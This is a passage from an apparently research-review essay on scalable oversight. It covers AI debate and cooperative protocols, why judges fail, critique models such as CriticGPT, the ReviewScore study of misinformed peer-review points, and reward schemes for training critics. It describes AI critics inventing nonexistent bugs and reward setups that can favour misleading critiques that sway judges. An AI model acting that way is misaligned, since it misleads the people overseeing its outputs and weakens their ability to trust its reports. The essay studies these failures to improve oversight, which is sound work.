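People's beliefs about the AI system also affect their verdicts. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions and told them that the model assisting them was correct most of the time. The model, a version of GPT-4, was right on 75 per cent of these questions. Some participants read its arguments for both answers before talking to it, which made them more accurate on the questions it had got wrong, but not more accurate overall. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, a 3-point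 loss in accuracy on the questions it got right would, for example, cancel a 9-point gain on the others.

In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This is consistent with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people using a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Much of the chatbot users' success may have come from answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the chatbot when they did not, which does not require evaluating its arguments.

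### Asking the models to settle it themselves

If judges are the weak point, one alternative is to leave them less to decide. Jiang and colleagues (July 2026) tested a cooperative protocol in which two models look for the crux of their disagreement and may change their answers. They used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one model of a pair had started with the right answer. Judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time under this protocol and 49.2 per cent under debate. The cooperative protocol did better in ten of the twelve combinations of models, judges and datasets.

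The judges contributed very little to this result. The models reached agreement on at least 96 per cent of questions, and in the published figures the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The verdicts were therefore effectively the models' own, much like the verdicts of the judge who believes everything in Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' work. Before any discussion, the better model in each pair was right 64.6 per cent of the time on average, so a judge who always trusted that model would have done slightly better.

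With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the weakest of three judges did better with cooperation, by 6.3 points, while the two stronger judges did better with debate, by 3.7 and 2.8 points. This result fits Jiang and colleagues' theorem but comes from a single pair of models. The researchers left out the other pair because its judges did not differ enough in ability.

### Misunderstanding, failing to check and refusing to change

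The evidence is clearest for failures to check. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, 89 to 100 per cent of the judges' wrongful approvals came from accepting the proposer's rule and then testing the answer only against that rule. These judges had followed the argument without questioning its main premise. The two judges that gained nothing from debate usually restated the debaters' claims as if that were verification. A reconstruction that listed "this rule fits every example" as a premise might have helped the first group by giving them a specific claim to test, but it would do little for a judge that was not going to test anything.

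Reluctance to give up a belief is harder to isolate. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study grew more confident in wrong answers after doing research, so a lack of information doesn't fully explain their errors. They may have been reluctant to change their minds, but they may also have misread what they found.

The evidence of misunderstanding is limited to individual cases, such as the distorted objection in the gpt-oss debate and the misread 7. None of these experiments measured how often judges or critics reconstructed an argument correctly. Jiang and colleagues published measures of verdicts, confidence and agreement, but not of whether the models found the right crux. AI judges in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) were instructed to identify the central arguments, note any that nobody answered and consider each in its strongest form. Following those instructions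 requires reconstructing the arguments, but a judge's verdict doesn't show whether it did this. Under the protocol in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), the judge evaluates the whole transcript without setting out the argument's structure or singling out a crux.

A debate can also reach the correct verdict even when a participant reads the argument badly. In a trial debate about a mathematical inequality, a critic accepted the proposer's key step without verifying it. The final answer happened to be right, so the debate would count as a success.

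### An experiment that would measure reconstruction

A direct test would use arguments whose structure the experimenters already know, and would vary how much help judges get in reading them.

1. The experimenters write short arguments in ordinary prose. Half are sound, and each of the others has one planted flaw in a stated premise, an unstated premise or an inference. Two people list every reconstruction they would accept.
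2. Judges say how likely they think the conclusion is, then read a debate about the argument. They can look up the facts it relies on, and the experimenters record whether they do.
3. One group of judges gets only the debate. A second also gets a correct reconstruction, a third gets one with a known error, and a fourth gets an ordinary summary of the same length.
4. After the verdict, judges say what the critic was attacking and what would be left of the argument if the critic were right.

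For the bus argument, the known error could be presenting the holiday and Nina's knee as linked premises.

If the correct reconstruction improved verdicts more than the summary did, misreading must have been causing some of the errors. Comparing the third group with the first would show how much harm a faulty reconstruction does. If judges could say exactly what the critic was attacking but never looked up the disputed fact, the problem would be a failure to check. If they looked it up, found that the critic was right and still kept their original opinion, the problem would be their prior belief.

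The experiment would need about 350 verdicts per group, or 1,400 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent. It should include both people and AI models as judges, since they may fail for different reasons.

An easier first step would be to reuse the debates that Elasky and colleagues have published. Researchers could ask each judge to restate the critic's objection before giving its verdict, then compare the verdicts that follow accurate restatements with those that follow inaccurate ones. This would give a first estimate of how often judges misread objections. It would not prove that misreading caused the wrong verdicts, because harder problems could lead to more misreadings and more wrong verdicts.

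## Critique protocols and mistaken critiques

In a critique protocol, unlike a debate, usually nobody replies to the critic, so only the judge can catch a misreading of the output. Elasky and colleagues found that one critique gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate, but they used programs and puzzle grids, where a judge can often test an objection directly. A judge who reads "this assumes that no buses run on public holidays" must instead reread the text to work out whether it does.

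### Early evidence that critiques help

Saunders and colleagues asked people to list as many flaws as they could in summaries of long passages. Some of them also saw eight critiques written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. This group listed about 50 per cent more flaws than the people who saw no critiques.

To check whether readers with model critiques were simply accepting bad suggestions, the researchers had people write some summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Readers with model critiques found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for readers without them. The writers of these summaries also judged every criticism, and accepted 71 per cent of those from readers with model critiques and 73 per cent of those from readers without them.

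The share of invalid criticisms hardly changed, but the figures imply that their number rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, while valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96. The check covered only summaries with a planted flaw, so it provides little evidence about mistaken criticism of good summaries. This matters because the model had to produce a critique even when a summary was perfect. Readers rated the model's ordinary summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average with help and 5.6 without it. Real flaws presumably explain some of that difference, but Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

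Their models could also detect flaws in summaries without explaining them. Choosing between two summaries worked better when based on the model's estimate of whether each had a flaw than when based on the flaws its critiques named. This gap did not narrow with larger models, although choosing by critiques worked better on two of four artificial tasks.

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered program. Training rewarded CriticGPT for critiques that people would rate highly. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. The researchers suspect this was because raters disagreed more about critiques when they had no known bug for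 comparison.

In one example, the program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether a file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT's critique was that a folder with a similar name would pass. In argument reconstruction terms, the program relied on the unstated premise that every path beginning with "/safedir" leads inside that folder, and a folder called "/safedir2" is a counterexample.

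CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. For models' naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time.

It also reported bugs that did not exist and made trivial complaints, less often than ChatGPT did but much more often than people. McAleese and colleagues found that the critics that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, since a longer list of complaints is likelier to contain both. They built a search that generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

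predicted rating + b × number of passages criticised.

A larger b produces longer critiques, which list more real problems and more imaginary ones. Nobody knew which setting would give the best training data, because testing each one would have meant repeating the whole training process.

Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, though still more than people working without it did. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, raters preferred these joint critiques to critiques by unassisted people more than 60 per cent of the time.

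CriticGPT also reviewed answers, mostly not code, that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24 per cent of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated such answers that poorly only 6 per cent of the time. The comparison is biased in the critic's favour, because the 24 per cent covers only answers it had flagged. The 24 per cent figure also means that about three-quarters of its reports were mistaken, unconvincing or about minor problems.

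### ReviewScore

Neither of these studies broke a critique into premises. *ReviewScore* comes closest to testing that approach directly. In it, Ryu and colleagues looked for factual errors in peer reviews. Peer review works much like a critique protocol, with the reviewer as critic and the paper as output.

In this dataset, a review point is "misinformed" if it is a question that the reviewed paper already answers, or a criticism that is false or has a false premise. The dataset contains 657 points from reviews of 45 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Of these, 143 are questions, 92 are bare claims such as "the findings are somewhat trivial", and 422 are arguments, or criticisms with reasons. The AAR engine turned the arguments into 1,748 stated and unstated premises, about four per argument.

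For the main part of the dataset, fifteen graduate students worked in groups of three on papers in their own areas. They scored each premise from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy, using the paper, its references or their own knowledge. A score of 1 or 2 counted as false, and an argument with at least one false premise counted as misinformed. By these standards, 15.2 per cent of criticisms and 26.4 per cent of questions were misinformed. The reviewers who wrote them were human experts who had volunteered to read the papers closely, so even careful critics evidently make this kind of mistake fairly often.

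The annotators agreed only moderately with one another, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.489. Alpha ranged from 0.254 to 0.663 across the five groups, and most of the disagreement came from annotators who knew less about the papers' subjects.

Eight language models from 2024 and 2025 then scored the same points. They spotted misinformed points with an F1 between 0.38 and 0.48, and their kappa with the human scores was between 0.26 and 0.38. Newer models may well do better.

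GPT-5 had the highest F1 on arguments, but it flagged more good criticisms than bad ones, an important practical problem that the F1 scores obscure. The published precision and recall suggest that 46 arguments were misinformed. GPT-5 flagged 62 arguments and was right about 26, so it missed 20 bad criticisms and wrongly flagged 36 good ones. The results for bare claims mean very little, because only five or six of those were misinformed.

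Some of the false alarms came from reading too literally. One reviewer wrote that a method used the prompt "let's do this step by step". All three annotators scored this premise 5. Claude Sonnet 4 scored it 2 because the paper's wording was "Let's think step by step".

### Did judging premises separately work better?

The annotators and models also scored each argument as a whole. The table compares their agreement under the two methods.

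| Model | F1, whole argument | F1, by premise | Kappa, whole argument | Kappa, by premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.157 | 0.462 | 0.120 | 0.261 |
| GPT-5 | 0.218 | 0.481 | 0.182 | 0.353 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.137 | 0.466 | 0.124 | 0.402 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.146 | 0.298 | 0.091 | 0.176 |

Every model agreed with people much more when both judged the premises. Ryu and colleagues conclude that premise-level scoring is more effective. They are probably right, because annotators had found it hard to give one score to a criticism that mixed true and false statements.

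But the table compares the whole-argument scores with people's overall impressions, and the premise scores with people's premise scores. It shows that models and people agree more easily about small factual questions than about large ones, which doesn't establish that adding up the small answers gives a better verdict on whether the criticism is fair.

The rule for combining the judgements of individual premises treats convergent reasons, which support a conclusion independently, as if they were linked and all had to be true. If a reviewer objects to a small sample and a missing control group, and there was a control group, the whole criticism counts as misinformed even if the sample was small. Errors also accumulate under this rule. A model that judges each premise correctly 90 per cent of the time will pass all four premises of a sound argument only about 66 per cent of the time, if its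 errors are independent. Ryu and colleagues tried a weighted average that gives trivial premises no weight, but it had little effect on agreement, partly because models and people disagreed about which premises were trivial.

The test was also easier than real use because annotators skipped the premises of any reconstruction they thought needed more than one or two minor changes. In real use, nobody would have removed the bad reconstructions, and a model might label a criticism false because of a premise that the engine had invented.

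### What a reply added

ICLR publishes authors' responses to their reviews, so Ryu and colleagues could test the effect of letting the other side reply. When Claude Sonnet 4 also read the authors' response, its F1 on arguments rose from 0.403 to 0.493 and its kappa from 0.272 to 0.338, but its F1 on questions did not change.

This gives some support to the idea that replies matter more for arguments in prose than for programs and puzzle grids. But authors have a reason to dismiss fair criticism, and the annotators were allowed to read the same responses. If the authors persuaded some annotators, the model's agreement with the annotators would rise even where the criticism was right. The test also covered only one model.

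### Rewarding a critic for better revisions

Developers could ask people to check every critique used in training, but that would be slow. A cheaper method is to let a model revise its answer after reading the critique, and reward the critic if the new answer is correct. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested three versions of this reward on mathematics problems. Let r(y) be 1 if the first answer is correct and 0 if not, and let r(y′) be the same for the revised answer. The critic received one of these:

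- r(y′), for a correct revised answer
- r(y′) − r(y), for an improvement
- 1 for a corrected mistake, 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right, and 0 otherwise

With either of the first two rewards, critics caused the other model to abandon fewer correct answers but did not get much better at fixing wrong ones. With the third reward, they fixed more mistakes but also caused the other model to abandon more correct answers. None of the rewards made critics better at recognising both right and wrong answers.

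Xi and colleagues therefore train the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only for saying correctly whether the original answer is right. In the second, its reward is

r(y′) + 0.2d,

where d is 1 if that verdict is correct, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, accuracy on a set of competition problems was 45.7 per cent without a critic and 58.4 per cent with this one. A critic from an earlier method that rewards only the revision raised it to 53.9 per cent. The bigger difference was in the critics' verdicts, which were right 85.2 per cent of the time under the two-stage method and 71.4 per cent under the earlier one.

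A critic can correctly judge an answer to be wrong but blame a step that was fine, and neither stage of the reward would penalise this mistake.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (June 2026), Jin, Li and colleagues address part of this problem with a method called critique distillation. They have a small model criticise a larger one, then train the larger model to answer without the critique as it would have with it. They keep a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance and usefulness. They added the second check because a correct revision might follow a critique that was vague, irrelevant or not responsible for the improvement.

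Their own experiments suggest that this happens. The larger model, Phi-4, wrote 16 answers to each prompt in an instruction-following test. At least one answer was right for 77.8 per cent of prompts without critiques, and for 90.8 per cent when Phi-4 revised each answer using a critique of that answer. When the researchers picked one of the 16 critiques at random and used it for all 16 answers, the figure was still 88.5 per cent. On a set of hard science questions, the reused critique kept about half of the gain.

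Most of those answers improved after a critique written for a different answer. Different answers to a prompt often share a fault, so a reused critique may sometimes have been accurate. But some of the gain could have come simply from trying again, and the experiment did not test Phi-4 revising its answers without a critique.

The results of training were less stable. Average accuracy on following instructions rose from 61.6 to 68.7 per cent. On science questions it rose from 38.2 to 42.7 per cent midway through training, then fell to 39.3 by the end.

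### Rewarding a critic for matching people's points

The alternative is to reward the critique's content. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to compare two responses, write a critique and pick the better response. A model can guess correctly half the time, and ordinary training would then reward whatever critique came with the guess.

To prevent this, they train a second model on 12,000 comparisons for which people had written critiques. It lists the key points that a good critique should make, then marks each one as matched, missing or incorrect. If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is

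2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that makes three of five key points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/(6 + 1 + 2), or about 0.67. The critic receives this score as a bonus only when it also picks the right response. The second model supplies key points for another 48,000 comparisons that have no human critiques.

With the bonus, 17.1 per cent of correct choices by Google's Gemma 3 12B came with an unreliable critique, compared with 25.8 per cent without it. GPT-5.5 graded the critiques, and "unreliable" meant that a critique's main points agreed too little with a person's, so a critique that made a different but valid point could count as unreliable. Even with the bonus, the F1 score between the model's points and people's was only 19.4 out of 100.

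Another gap in the formula is that it counts only mistakes about the listed key points, so a critic that made all five points and added three imaginary flaws would still score 1. The trained critics did not write noticeably longer critiques than the others, which suggests that they were not padding them with invented flaws, but Li, Wang and colleagues did not measure such flaws separately.

Rewarding a critic for matching people also gives it no credit for finding flaws that people miss, which is the main reason to use a strong critic for oversight. Planting flaws, as in CriticGPT's training, avoids this problem because the person who planted the flaw knows where it is.

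### A rewarded critique that misreads the argument

Suppose someone asks a model whether the 7:40 bus runs tomorrow. It answers, "No, because tomorrow is a public holiday." In fact, the 7:40 has run every day since the timetable changed in May. A critic writes, "This is wrong. It assumes that no buses run on public holidays, but the airport bus does. Check the timetable."

The model checks the timetable and changes its answer to yes. The critic earns one reward because the revised answer is correct and another because it rightly called the original answer wrong. The critique might well pass a relevance check too, since it is about buses and holidays. Yet the original answer assumed only that the 7:40 doesn't run, not that no buses run, so the airport bus is irrelevant. The only useful part of the critique was "Check the timetable", which would be good advice about almost any answer to this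 question.

Scoring by key points would instead give the critique a 0. A person would point out that the 7:40 now runs on holidays, and the critique does not mention this.

Now suppose the timetable never changed and the original answer was right. The model checks the timetable and keeps its answer, so the critic again earns the reward for a correct revised answer, although it loses the reward for its verdict. A judge who reads the same critique without a timetable may reject the correct answer, because the point about the airport bus is true and sounds like a refutation. Training on revisions therefore selects critiques that are useful to a model that can recheck its answer, and these may not be the critiques that inform a judge who has to rely on them.

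### When to check a critique premise by premise

Some critiques don't need to be reconstructed as arguments. If a critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge can run the program on that input. If a critique only prompts another attempt and something else checks the result, the critique's accuracy matters less. Bare claims such as "the findings are trivial" have no premises to separate.

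The case for checking is strongest when the judge would reject an output because of a critique, nobody can reply to it, and the critique gives reasons that the judge can look up. Checking takes considerable time and computation. The AAR engine needed about three rounds of drafting per criticism, with several model calls in each, before anyone had judged a premise. The fifteen students spent 244 hours on 573 review points, or roughly 25 minutes per point across three annotators, about eight and a half minutes each. This includes some scoring that an ordinary judge could skip.

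Having a model screen the critiques would save time but miss a lot. Rechecking only the 62 arguments that GPT-5 flagged would take about nine hours at the students' pace and would find 26 of the 46 misinformed ones.

Checking a single premise may be more efficient than reconstructing the full argument. Most critiques contain at least one premise about the output, such as "the answer assumes that no buses run on public holidays". The judge can compare that premise with the original text without knowing anything about buses, and if it is wrong, the rest of the objection may not matter. If a model wrote the output and can still respond, the judge can use one more call to ask whether it made that assumption. The judge could then fully reconstruct only the critiques that pass this check and would change the verdict.
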